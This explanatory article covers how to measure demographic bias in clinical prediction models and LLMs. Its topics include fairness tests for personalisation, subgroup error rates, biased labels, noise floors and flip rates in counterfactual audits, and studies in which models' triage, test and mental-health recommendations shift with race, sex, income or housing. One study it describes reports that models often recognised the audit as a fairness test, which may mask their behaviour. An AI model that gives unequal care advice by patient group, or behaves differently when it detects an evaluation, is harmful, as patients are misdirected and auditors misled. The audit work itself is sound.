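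To see what the model associated with each group, the researchers gave it a single attribute, such as race or gender, and no clinical information. In the United States, diagnosed diabetes is most common among Black adults and least common among white adults, and men have a higher risk than women. The model's answers sometimes followed this pattern. At other times it claimed that white people have the higher rate, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and it also contradicted itself about whether men or women have the higher risk. The size and direction of its adjustment for a patient's group could depend on the wording of the prompt, whereas a doctor who adjusts risk for ancestry applies the same adjustment each time.

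### Does each group gain?

Patient context can improve accuracy on average while reducing it for one group. Suppose 80% of a clinic's patients are in group A and 20% are in group B. A generic model, which does not use group membership, is wrong for 20% of the patients in each group. The developer then adds group membership as an input to make a personalised model.

| | Share of patients | Generic error | Personalised error | Gain |
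|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 16% | +4 points |
| Group B | 20% | 20% | 24% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 20% | 17.6% | +2.4 points |

Among 1,000 patients, the change leads to 32 fewer wrong predictions in group A and 8 more in group B. A report of overall accuracy would show an improvement, even though patients in group B would have given up personal information for less accurate predictions.

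Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turned this into a test. Write R_g for the error rate in group g, h₀ for the generic model and h_g for the personalised model when it is told that the patient belongs to group g. The gain for the group is its error under the generic model minus its error under the personalised one:

gain for g = R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g)

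They call the use of a group attribute fair if it meets two conditions:

- **Rationality:** R_g(h₀) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0 for every group. Nobody's group does worse than it would under the generic model.
- **Envy-freeness:** R_g(h_g′) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0 for every pair of groups g and g′. No group would get better predictions by claiming to be another group.

If either condition fails, some patients have a reason to lie about themselves or leave the question blank. A developer can check both conditions by training one additional, generic model and comparing errors on patients left out of both models' training data.

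Extra information can do harm partly because developers usually fit a model to minimize total errors, and a simple model may be able to improve accuracy for most groups only by reducing it for one. Suriyakumar and colleagues give an invented example with 101 patients. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have the disease, while none of the 24 young women and none of the 27 older men do. With no patient information, the generic model calls everyone healthy and makes 50 errors.

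Now suppose the personalised model adds one amount to the risk score for being female and another for being older. Older men must score low and older women high, so the amount for being female has to be large. Young men must also score high. A young woman's score is the young man's high score plus the amount for being female, so the model classifies all 24 young women as ill. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are now among young women, for whom the generic model was always right. A separate term for each combination of age and sex would solve the problem if the developer had enough patients in each group to estimate it.

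Something similar happened with real data. A model that screened 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, had an error rate of 20.4% without using their age and sex and 19.4% with them. The error rate fell from 38.1% to 26.8% among women under 30, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% among women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% among men under 30. These increases amount to only about three of the 123 older women and one or two of the 49 young men, so the researchers report a statistical test alongside the gains.

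They applied that test to six clinical datasets, using the kind of model that developers of medical risk scores most often build. In four of the six, at least one group had significantly more errors than necessary. When they instead measured how well the model ranked patients or how reliable its risk estimates were, at least one group did significantly worse than necessary in five. No method of adding the attributes avoided harm in every dataset. Training a separate model for each group can capture any difference between groups, but it leaves each model with less data to learn from. In one dataset, this approach raised the error for people over 30 with HIV. For many groups, the test detected neither gain nor harm. The researchers suggest that in such cases a developer may prefer not to ask for information as sensitive as HIV status.

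Their most detailed case concerns 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury, about half of whom died. Adding sex and race to a model that predicted death reduced its overall error by 1.4 percentage points. Error fell by 8.1 points for white men, but rose by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men of other races. Men in this last group would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race, so the model also failed the envy-freeness condition.

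Black women gained 3.5 points, yet the model was still wrong for 55.5% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. They gained 33.1 points from a model fitted only to Black women. A group can therefore pass the test even when the system is useless for it, so a tester has to look at the error rate as well as the gain. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 400 patients across six groups.

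Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that a clinical model should use race only where there is evidence of a gain. This standard offers a way to settle particular disputes about race adjustment with data. Their simplest remedy is to give each group predictions from the model that works best for that group.

The same check should work on an LLM without any training. A tester would take real cases with known answers, run each one without the attribute, with the patient's true attribute, and with a false one, and then compare error rates within each group. The gaps in the diabetes study can't replace this check because they don't show which group's results changed. When the gap for Black patients in Boston shrank from 23 points to 3, the model may have caught more cases among Black patients or fewer among everyone else.

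### Measuring accuracy group by group

Subgroup accuracy is how often a system is right for one group of patients, measured separately. A single percentage is often too crude, because missing an illness and raising a false alarm do different kinds of damage. Evaluators therefore use more specific measures, in which "flagged" means that the system predicts illness or recommends action:

- **Sensitivity gap:** P(flagged | ill, group A) − P(flagged | ill, group B). If the system catches 90% of heart attacks in men and 75% in women, the gap is 15 points.
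- **False-positive gap:** P(flagged | well, group A) − P(flagged | well, group B). It shows which group bears more of the unnecessary tests and worry.
- **Calibration:** among patients to whom the system assigns a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the disease, and this should hold in each group and at every level of risk.

When disease rates differ between groups, an imperfect system can't score the same for each group on all of these measures. In the previous section's example, a test had the same sensitivity and the same 10% false-positive rate in both groups, yet a positive result meant a 50% chance of disease in the first group and 15.5% in the second.

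Suppose a developer wants a positive result to mean 50% in both groups. Among 1,000 people in the second group, 20 are ill and the test catches 18, so it can afford only 18 false alarms among the 980 healthy people. That is a false-positive rate of 1.8%, against 10% in the first group. The general relation is:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V

Here p is the disease rate in the group and V is the chance that a flagged patient has the disease. If p differs between two groups, they can't have the same sensitivity, false-positive rate and V, unless the system never raises a false alarm or never catches a case. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016.

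A system can therefore be fair on one measure and unfair on another. Which measure matters more depends on what happens after the system flags a patient. For a cancer that doctors can cure if they catch it early, lower sensitivity in one group leads to avoidable deaths. If the next step is a risky operation, false positives matter more. Whichever measure is used, a system that is worse at recognising illness in one group is still a problem, because better data or a better model could reduce both kinds of error for that group.

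Small groups add another difficulty. A rough 95% interval for accuracy is:

accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

The records that Sayres and colleagues used came from 1,499 white patients, 47 Asian patients and 4 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. If a system answered one question per patient and was right for 80% of each group, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2 points either way for white patients. For Asian patients it would be about 11 points either way, so a true accuracy of 70% would be hard to rule out. Four patients are too few for the formula to give a sensible interval.

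Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it is calculated only from patients who have the disease. If one in ten of the 47 Asian patients had the disease, the estimate would rest on about five people, and one missed case would change it by 20 percentage points. Splitting patients by both race and sex makes the groups even smaller. When a test finds no significant gap for a small group, it has often included too few patients to detect one.

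### When the target is wrong

All these measures compare the system's output with an answer that somebody has judged correct. If that answer is skewed, a system can look equally accurate for everyone while treating one group much worse.

The best-known case is a risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes with extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the score at a large hospital. The score didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Its cost predictions were well calibrated, as Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

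At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The score would therefore have passed an audit that checked it only against costs. Enrolling patients by their health instead would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

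LLM evaluations also measure accuracy against labels that can be wrong. The diabetes study used recorded diagnoses as the right answers, so it counted patients with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy. In one of the triage datasets that Lee and colleagues used, the right answer was the urgency level a nurse assigned on arrival, which they note is prone to mistakes. If nurses underrated the urgency of chest pain in women, an LLM would score higher for repeating that error than for correcting it. The Korean dataset's labels are more reliable because experts reviewed them afterwards.

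### Unequal accuracy in current systems

The diabetes study also compared how well models ranked real patients from each group. The best was a specialised neural network that received no demographic details. Given one Boston patient who developed diabetes and one who didn't, it ranked the first higher 67.5% of the time. Among Asian patients it did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, while a small fine-tuned LLM scored 56.4% for the group it ranked least accurately. The comparison is uncertain because there were so few Asian patients, but it illustrates that leaving race out of a system doesn't make it equally accurate for every group.

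In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used chest X-rays from five datasets to test models that combine images and text. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more consistently than radiologists did, and the problem was worse for some combinations of groups, such as Black women.

Benchmarks for LLMs more often take one case and change the patient's description. *FairMedQA* (2025) contains 4,806 counterfactual pairs made from 801 vignettes, covering race, sex and income. Both versions in a pair have the same correct answer, so the evaluators can compare a model's accuracy on, for example, the Black and white versions. They found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points across twelve models.

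To build the pairs, the benchmark's creators first removed identity markers from exam questions. An LLM then rewrote each question for a particular group. If the new version did not cause a test model, GPT-4o-mini, to answer incorrectly, the LLM rewrote it again, for up to three rounds. The benchmark is therefore a stress test. It shows how large a gap rewriting designed to cause errors can produce, but not how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

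The rewriting also changed details other than the patient's identity. An earlier version of the paper, in which the benchmark was called AMQA, gives the example of a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer whose ears start ringing after chemotherapy. The question is how the drug responsible works. The drug is cisplatin, a standard treatment known to damage hearing, so the right answer is that it cross-links DNA. The white patient lives in an affluent suburb and was treated at a nationally recognised cancer centre. The Black patient went to a community clinic, and because of his insurance he "was not eligible for certain standard regimens".

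A careful doctor might well conclude from that last detail that the second man had received a different drug. If a model gets his case wrong, the mistake could come from his race, his income, his sexuality (the text calls him bisexual and the white man heterosexual) or a sensible inference about his treatment. Human reviewers checked the rewritten questions, but the clinical facts differ in at least this pair. The gaps in *FairMedQA* are therefore good evidence that social detail can lead models to wrong answers, but much weaker evidence about the effect of race alone.

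The earlier version tested five models and found that more capable models didn't always have smaller gaps between groups. Qwen-Max was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on every group's questions but had larger gaps. GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy and the smallest gaps.

Lee and colleagues varied only sex and race. They gave each real emergency patient 12 descriptions, combining two sexes with six racial categories, and kept the clinical details fixed. Seven models rated the resulting 2,280 cases from 1 (most urgent) to 5. GPT-4o mini's ratings averaged 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for white men, a difference of two thirds of a level.

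Race had a significant effect in five of the seven models and sex in three. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of either, although the paper describes bias in all seven. Several models rated patients from some minority groups as more urgent than white patients, the reverse of the usual disparities in care.

The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, because it includes no correct rating for these patients. If an expert panel rated them 2.4 on average, the model would be about right for Native Hawaiian women but would leave white men waiting too long. If the panel's average were 3.0, the model would be right for white men but would move the women ahead of sicker people. Lee and colleagues assume that triage should not depend on sex or race, since the US triage guidelines set no separate rules for either. Under that assumption, the two ratings can't both be right, but the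 difference alone doesn't show which patients the model rated wrongly.

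## How can an audit tell bias from ordinary variation?

A counterfactual audit changes one attribute of a patient, such as race, and checks whether a model's advice changes with it. Chatbots often give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the changes in any audit have nothing to do with the attribute, and an auditor needs to know how many.

Suppose an auditor wants to find out whether race affects a chatbot's advice to a 50-year-old man who has had a cough and a mild fever for five days. The audit has six steps:

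1. Choose cases in which the attribute shouldn't matter. Race has no bearing on whether this man should see a doctor today. An auditor who tested sex with questions about zolpidem would count correct doses as bias.
2. Write the pairs. One version describes a Black man and the other a white man, and everything else is the same.
3. Run each version several times, in a new conversation each time, with the settings that real users get.
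4. Turn each answer into an action with a rule set in advance, such as "tells the patient to see a doctor today, yes or no".
5. Compare the two versions with each other, and compare repeated runs of the same version.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.

The first two steps are harder than they look. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, tested clinical AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several stages. Before testing, they listed which differences they would accept. For example, they considered it defensible to refer patients with limited English more often, but not to vary pain relief by type of insurance. An early version of their prompts mentioned language only when the patient's English was limited, which made those prompts longer than the others. They fixed this by stating "full English" or "limited English" in every prompt.

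Audits usually test many groups and many actions, so they need to correct for multiple comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, an auditor who makes 36 independent comparisons has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model ignores the patient attributes being tested. The Holm correction limits that chance to 5%. It requires the smallest of the 36 p-values to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

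### Why a flip rate can hide a real difference

Suppose the chatbot tells the white patient to see a doctor today with probability p, and the Black patient with probability q. The auditor runs each version once. The advice flips if only the first patient gets a "yes" or only the second does:

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the white patient's version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the noise floor for that version. The floor for the other version is 2q(1 − q). Their average is:

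average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves only the effect of race:

flip rate − average floor = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

Because the difference is squared, small effects barely raise the flip rate. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.40, the chatbot sends Black patients to the doctor ten percentage points more often, but the flip rate is 0.46, only one point above the average floor of 0.45.

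The auditor also has to measure both floors, which in this example are 0.42 for the white patient's version and 0.48 for the Black patient's. An auditor who measured only the Black patient's floor would find a flip rate below it and might conclude that race made no difference.

The flip rate alone therefore can't show whether a model is biased, because it can be above zero without bias and at the floor with it. The signed difference, q − p, is a better measure because it shows the size and direction of the ten-point gap. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 cases like this one, once in each version. About 460 pairs will flip. In 280 of them only the Black patient is advised to see a doctor, and in 180 only the white patient is. If race had no effect, the split would be close to 230 each way, and chance would produce one this uneven only about three times in a million. This calculation is the McNemar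 test, which treats each flipped pair as a coin toss and doesn't need repeated runs.

The signed difference can miss effects that go in opposite directions, because they cancel out. For example, a chatbot might send Black patients to the doctor more often for a cough and less often for a headache. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of 300 cases. When the attribute raised the probability of an action by ten points in every case, the signed test detected the effect 94% of the time. When the attribute raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test gave a significant result only 5% of the time, though the flip rate was almost the same. To find effects that cancel out, an auditor has to run both versions of each case many times and examine each case separately.

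### How often do medical models contradict themselves?

Bellibatlu and colleagues also measured noise floors directly. They wrote 16 cases, ranging from clear to borderline, and had a model work through each one in stages. It judged urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, reassessed the patient, prescribed and wrote up the case. They ran each case ten times with the same prompts and recorded six yes-or-no actions per run. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so the 16 cases and six actions gave 4,320 comparisons for the main model. The action differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

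They then ran the same cases on five other models. The table gives the percentage of repeated pairs in which the action changed even though the harness's instructions and the patient's description stayed the same.

| Action | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 4B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
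| Give any opioid | 2.5 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| Refer | 7.5 | 3.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.4 |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6 | 6.7 | 43.9 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2 | 4.2 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 31.2 |
| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 17.9 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 18.1 |
| All six | 8.7 | 6.7 | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 23.7 |

A floor can't exceed 50% in the long run, so Phi-3 mini's decisions to refer were close to coin tosses. Model size didn't predict the floor. Qwen3 4B had the lowest overall floor and Phi-3 mini the highest, though they were the two smallest models of known size. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor separately for each model and each action.

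The figures for single actions are rough because there were only 16 cases. For Haiku's hospital admissions, the 95% interval runs from 5.1% to 24.2%. The floor for controlled drugs may be high because the researchers gave the models no criteria for when to advise caution. The panel also didn't include the strongest current models.

Most of the variation came from a few cases. Haiku made the same decision in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action. An auditor could reduce the ordinary variation by keeping only clear-cut cases, but a small effect of a patient's race is most likely to change the advice in borderline cases.

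Setting a model's temperature to zero also reduces the noise, because the model then always picks the most likely next token. At this setting, three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer gave identical answers each time, and Phi-3 mini's floor fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. On a commercial server, gpt-oss-20b still gave conflicting answers in 2.4% of comparisons, down from 10.0%. Servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can alter the rounding in the model's calculations.

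But if patients use the chatbot at a higher temperature, an audit at zero tests a different system. If the model always took the more likely action, probabilities of 49% and 51% for the same action would produce opposite advice every time, while 5% and 45% would produce identical advice. Taking a majority vote over five runs has a similar drawback, and it reduced Haiku's floor only from 8.7% to 5.3%.

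A small pilot shows how easily noise can look like bias. Changing the patient from a privately insured white man to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, flipped 6 of 24 actions. Repeating the original prompt flipped 5 of 24. Without that control, the 6 flips would have looked like a 25% effect. Even this comparison was faulty, because the model had declined one of the original prompts and the replacement had extra wording that the other patients' prompts lacked.

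Flips can also come from medical error. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a second flip rate, restricted to pairs in which both actions are clinically acceptable. If either an anti-inflammatory or a weak opioid would be reasonable for a patient's pain, a change from one to the other would count, but a change to no pain relief wouldn't. The restricted rate would measure how an attribute affects choices that guidelines leave open.

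The restricted rate would also miss the worst cases, in which a patient's race pushes the advice outside the acceptable range, so an auditor would still need the unrestricted signed difference. The researchers haven't calculated the restricted rate yet because clinicians must first agree on which actions are acceptable. So far, one geriatrician has reviewed four draft ranges, two of them outside her specialty.

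A low flip rate also doesn't show that a model responds to the clinical facts that should change its advice. *Beyond Accuracy* has a related check that asks a model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. For example, in a question about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, changing the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg raises the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Six models made a valid change in only 228 of 900 attempts.

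### Enough cases and the right controls

Running 16 cases ten times each produces 160 answers per version, but those answers aren't independent. If a model responds oddly to one case, ten runs repeat the same oddity. The auditor should therefore average the runs within each case and treat the case as the unit of analysis. With six cases, a two-sided sign test can't give a p-value below 2/2⁶, or 0.031, even if all six differences point the same way. That is too high to be significant at the 0.05 level after a Holm correction for two comparisons.

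An audit can remove some of the noise by matching seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. In an idealised version of the cough example, the chatbot draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends the patient to the doctor if the number is below 0.30 for the white patient or 0.40 for the Black one. If both versions use the same number, the advice flips only when that number is between 0.30 and 0.40. The flip rate falls from 46% to 10%, and in every flip only the Black patient is sent to the doctor.

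Matching seeds works less neatly with real models, because each random choice picks a single token and the two answers soon diverge. Some commercial services ignore seeds altogether. A flip rate from matched seeds also isn't comparable with a noise floor from different seeds. In this example, that would mean comparing 10% with 45%, and a real effect would look far smaller than the noise.

A result of "no significant difference" means little without the minimum detectable difference. This is the smallest true difference that the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting:

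minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × s / √n

Here n is the number of cases and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions of a case. With one run of each version in the cough example, s is about 0.67. An audit of 100 such cases could reliably detect a difference of 19 percentage points, and detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 350 cases. Running each version more than once makes s smaller, so the audit needs fewer cases.

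To show that any difference is negligible, an auditor should set an equivalence margin in advance, such as 5 points either way, and check that the whole confidence interval falls within it. With that margin, an estimate of 1 point would pass if its interval ran from −2 to 4 but fail if it ran from −9 to 11, although neither result would differ significantly from zero. Young and Matthews (2026) combine these four safeguards in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

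Some models may react to any extra words, so an audit also needs a control that adds a neutral detail. In their pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues added the patient's eye colour to one control prompt and an invented nationality to another. They count an attribute's effect as credible only to the extent that it exceeds the largest effect among the controls, which include a plain repeat of the prompt.

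The more groups an audit compares, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. Suppose a chatbot sends everyone with the cough to the doctor 30% of the time, whatever their race or sex. Two runs will disagree 42% of the time. But if the auditor describes the patient in eight ways, at least one of the eight answers will differ from the others 94% of the time. An auditor who doesn't correct for the number of groups can therefore mistake noise for bias. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, makes the same point about comparing the spread across many groups with the variation expected between two runs.

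### When the method produces the finding

An audit with a proper noise floor can still be misleading, because its result may depend on how the auditor signals the patient's group, asks the question or scores the reply.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of signalling a user's race. In one health question, a user who had had unexplained weight loss for two days asked whether to see a doctor. To signal that the user was Black, the researchers said so directly, gave a name such as Tyrone, rewrote the message in African American English, or put a Black user's earlier conversation before it. They used the same methods for white users, except that the dialect comparison used standard English. Including similar questions about pay and the law, the study covered 14.8 million prompts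 and three models.

The type of cue used to signal race affected the answers more than the race itself. When Black and white users' versions used the same type of cue, the answers shifted in nearly the same pattern across prompts (a correlation of about 0.98). Different cues for the same race produced less similar patterns (about 0.66). In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave significant results in opposite directions on which race got more favourable answers. An auditor who used a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. With so many prompts, though, even a very small difference can count as a reversal.

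The cues also differed in how clearly they conveyed race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list used, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. An audit that uses names may therefore find no difference only because the model didn't register the patient's race.

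OLMo2 7B never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. The wording itself probably caused the shift. Patients who write in that dialect would still get different advice, but the remedy might not be the same as for a model that infers race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each one separately.

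*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) examined whether the format of the question changes the bias an audit finds. In an earlier study of charitable aid by Martin Lukk, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage. Five models rated cases from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked cases in groups of four, with only names to signal race and sex.

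The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. To check that the audit could detect bias, the researchers planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. Lukk's largest ranking effect was 0.067 positions. After collecting more data, the researchers could rule out an effect that small in the hiring rankings, but not in the triage rankings. The triage cases came from *AgentFairBench*, where expert agreement on the right decision was 67% for triage, compared with 92% for lending.

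The order of the list had a clearer effect. Models ranked the first case listed 0.11 positions higher on average, whoever it described. That estimate was about twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, although it's uncertain which effect is really larger. If an audit always listed the white patient first, it could misreport this order effect as a preference for white patients.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a false result in their own work. When they reworded the hiring instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But they had made an error in assigning names, so the applications with Black names were weaker. Under the original instructions, those applications had averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.

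Side-by-side comparisons of otherwise identical cases could not show whether the models were biased. The models ranked all four cases in a group equally whenever they differed only in race, but also whenever they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the researchers asked about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time for both kinds of comparison. The ties could reflect equal treatment, recognition of the test, or the permission to give equal ranks to equal cases.

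Open-ended advice needs a further step, because someone has to decide what each answer recommends. Auditors often give this job to another LLM. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three models judge the same answers to patients' questions about mental health. The judges recorded whether each answer suggested managing at home, seeking medical care, or getting tests or a specialist. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

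κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The average kappa between judges was 0.118, far below the 0.60 that researchers commonly require of human raters. Raw agreement can be high even when kappa is low. Two of the judges agreed on 97.6% of answers about tests and specialists, but their kappa was zero because both almost always recorded "no".

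The choice of judge could reverse a finding. With one judge, patients who wrote with few details got advice to seek care significantly more often than patients who wrote with attention to detail. With another judge assessing the same answers, they got it significantly less often. Differences by race and gender in the recommended treatment weren't significant with any judge. All three judges were small models, and stronger ones may agree more, but an auditor who uses only one can't tell whether another would agree with it. Liu and colleagues advise using several judges and publishing how well they agree.

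### Changed answers and changed reasoning

*Beyond Accuracy* reports a flip rate without a floor for ordinary variation. Six models answered 150 questions from US medical licensing exams, first unchanged and then with each of six opening phrases that gave the patient's sex and race. The answer differed from the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%.

Some of those changes had little to do with race or sex. If a question didn't open with the patient's age in a form the software recognised, the software gave the patient's age as 45, even if the case was about a newborn. In one question about a 25-year-old woman with double vision, the software put a phrase about a 45-year-old white man directly before her description, so the opening sentence seemed to describe two patients. MedGemma 27B changed its answer for four of the six phrases, but nobody could tell whether it was responding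 to the patient's race, sex or age, or to a garbled sentence.

The study could have measured a noise floor because it ran each question ten times, but the paper describes using those runs only to supply the original answer for the test of small clinical changes. It doesn't report how often the repeated answers differed, though some probably did, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. The 20.3% is within the range of overall noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues found, but multiple-choice questions may have quite different floors from yes-or-no actions.

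The total is also hard to reconcile with the models' individual change rates, which range from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B and average 36%. Every model had the same number of comparisons, so this average should equal the overall rate, but it is much higher and the paper doesn't explain why. The study is good evidence that the models' answers were unstable, but it can't show how much of the instability came from race or sex.

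A model can also give the same answer for different reasons. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *MEDEQUALQA*, looked for this by changing only the patient's gender, mainly through pronouns. They made "he", "she" and "they" versions of 2,000 medical questions. Physicians marked the most important findings in each question, and the researchers made further versions with one of those findings removed. They gave the resulting set of about 69,000 items to GPT-4.1.

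One audit compared the model's explanations by semantic similarity. Software turns each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The average score for each pair of versions was between 0.844 and 0.856, and the lowest 5% of scores fell below about 0.73 to 0.75.

A similarity score doesn't show what changed, so the researchers read a sample of pairs with scores near that lower limit. They sorted the differences into four types:

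- The explanation gave the most weight to a different finding.
- It considered the possibilities in a different order.
- It added or left out a step in diagnosis or treatment.
- Its tone became more or less assertive.

About 80% of the sampled pairs showed one of the first two. In one example, a retired shipbuilder who had previously had chest radiotherapy was short of breath. The explanation for the original version gave workplace asbestos exposure as the cause, while the one for the "they" version gave the radiotherapy.

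Ghosh and colleagues present such shifts as a problem that can arise even when the diagnosis stays the same. But the final answer also changed in three of the four examples they print, including the shipbuilder's, and they don't report how often answers changed overall. In each of those three, one explanation relies on a finding that the other leaves out or treats as absent. In the shipbuilder's case, GPT-4.1 cited calcified plaques on the X-ray when it blamed asbestos, but didn't list them among the results in its other explanation. It may have overlooked the plaques, or the two prompts may have contained different findings.

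An audit needs a baseline for how much a model's explanations vary when the same prompt is repeated, just as it does for answers, and the study doesn't report one. If repeated explanations also had an average similarity of 0.85, the pronouns made no measurable difference, whereas an average of 0.95 would mean they had a clear effect. Running the unchanged questions a second time would have provided this baseline.

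## Do stated race, sex and income change recommendations?

The largest audit so far found that stated race, sex and income do change recommendations. A team led by Mahmud Omar gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations about triage, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where several of the researchers work.

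The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ than for other patients, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that all nine models showed these patterns, which remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

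The largest reported effect is on mental health assessments, which the models recommended six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups. Sources differ on what this rate is compared with. *AI health literacy* compares it with the rate for other groups, while the abstract in *Nature Medicine* compares it with how often an assessment was clinically indicated, using a baseline from physicians.

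The two comparisons can give very different numbers. Suppose physicians would refer 2% of patients, and a model refers 8% of patients with no label and 13% of those with a particular label. The labelled patients get referrals at 6.5 times the physicians' rate, but at only 1.6 times the rate of unlabelled patients. Most of the excess over the physicians' rate would then come from the model over-referring patients whether or not they have the label.

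Triage priority also changed, but Mount Sinai says the models changed their decisions only "occasionally". The audit can detect very small effects because nine models and 1,000 cases give 9,000 answers to each question for each background. If those answers were independent, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points between two backgrounds would be statistically significant, though few patients would notice it.

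Some of the differences could have a clinical reason. Serious mental illness is more common among homeless people, and they have no home to recover in after treatment. A doctor might therefore ask a homeless patient about their mental health and where they will recover, and admit them to hospital sooner. If the physicians in the study judged the cases without labels, their baseline wouldn't show what they would do for a patient they knew was homeless.

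It's harder to justify recommending a mental health assessment because a patient with a broken wrist is gay. Depression is more common on average among LGBTQIA+ people, but a doctor would learn more from a couple of screening questions than from the label. The difference in scans between high-income and low-income patients has no medical basis, since a high income doesn't make a brain bleed more likely. It harms low-income patients when they miss a scan they need, and high-income patients when they get needless radiation and expense from a scan they don't.

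### The same pattern in stomach and bowel complaints

Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, used a similar design with ten models. An OpenAI model wrote 100 clinic cases, and two senior gastroenterologists reviewed them. Each case had one version with no social details and 33 that each described the patient differently. The models answered four questions about each version, giving 136,000 answers in total. The questions were whether the bowel disease was functional (a disorder such as irritable bowel syndrome, with no visible damage) and whether the patient needed further tests, an endoscopy or a mental health referral.

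The clearest differences were in mental health referrals. The table compares some of the groups with patients who had no label.

| Label | Odds ratio for a mental health referral | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black and unhoused | 1.63 | 1.33–1.99 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 | 1.23–1.84 |
| Low income | 1.49 | 1.21–1.82 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 | 1.21–1.81 |
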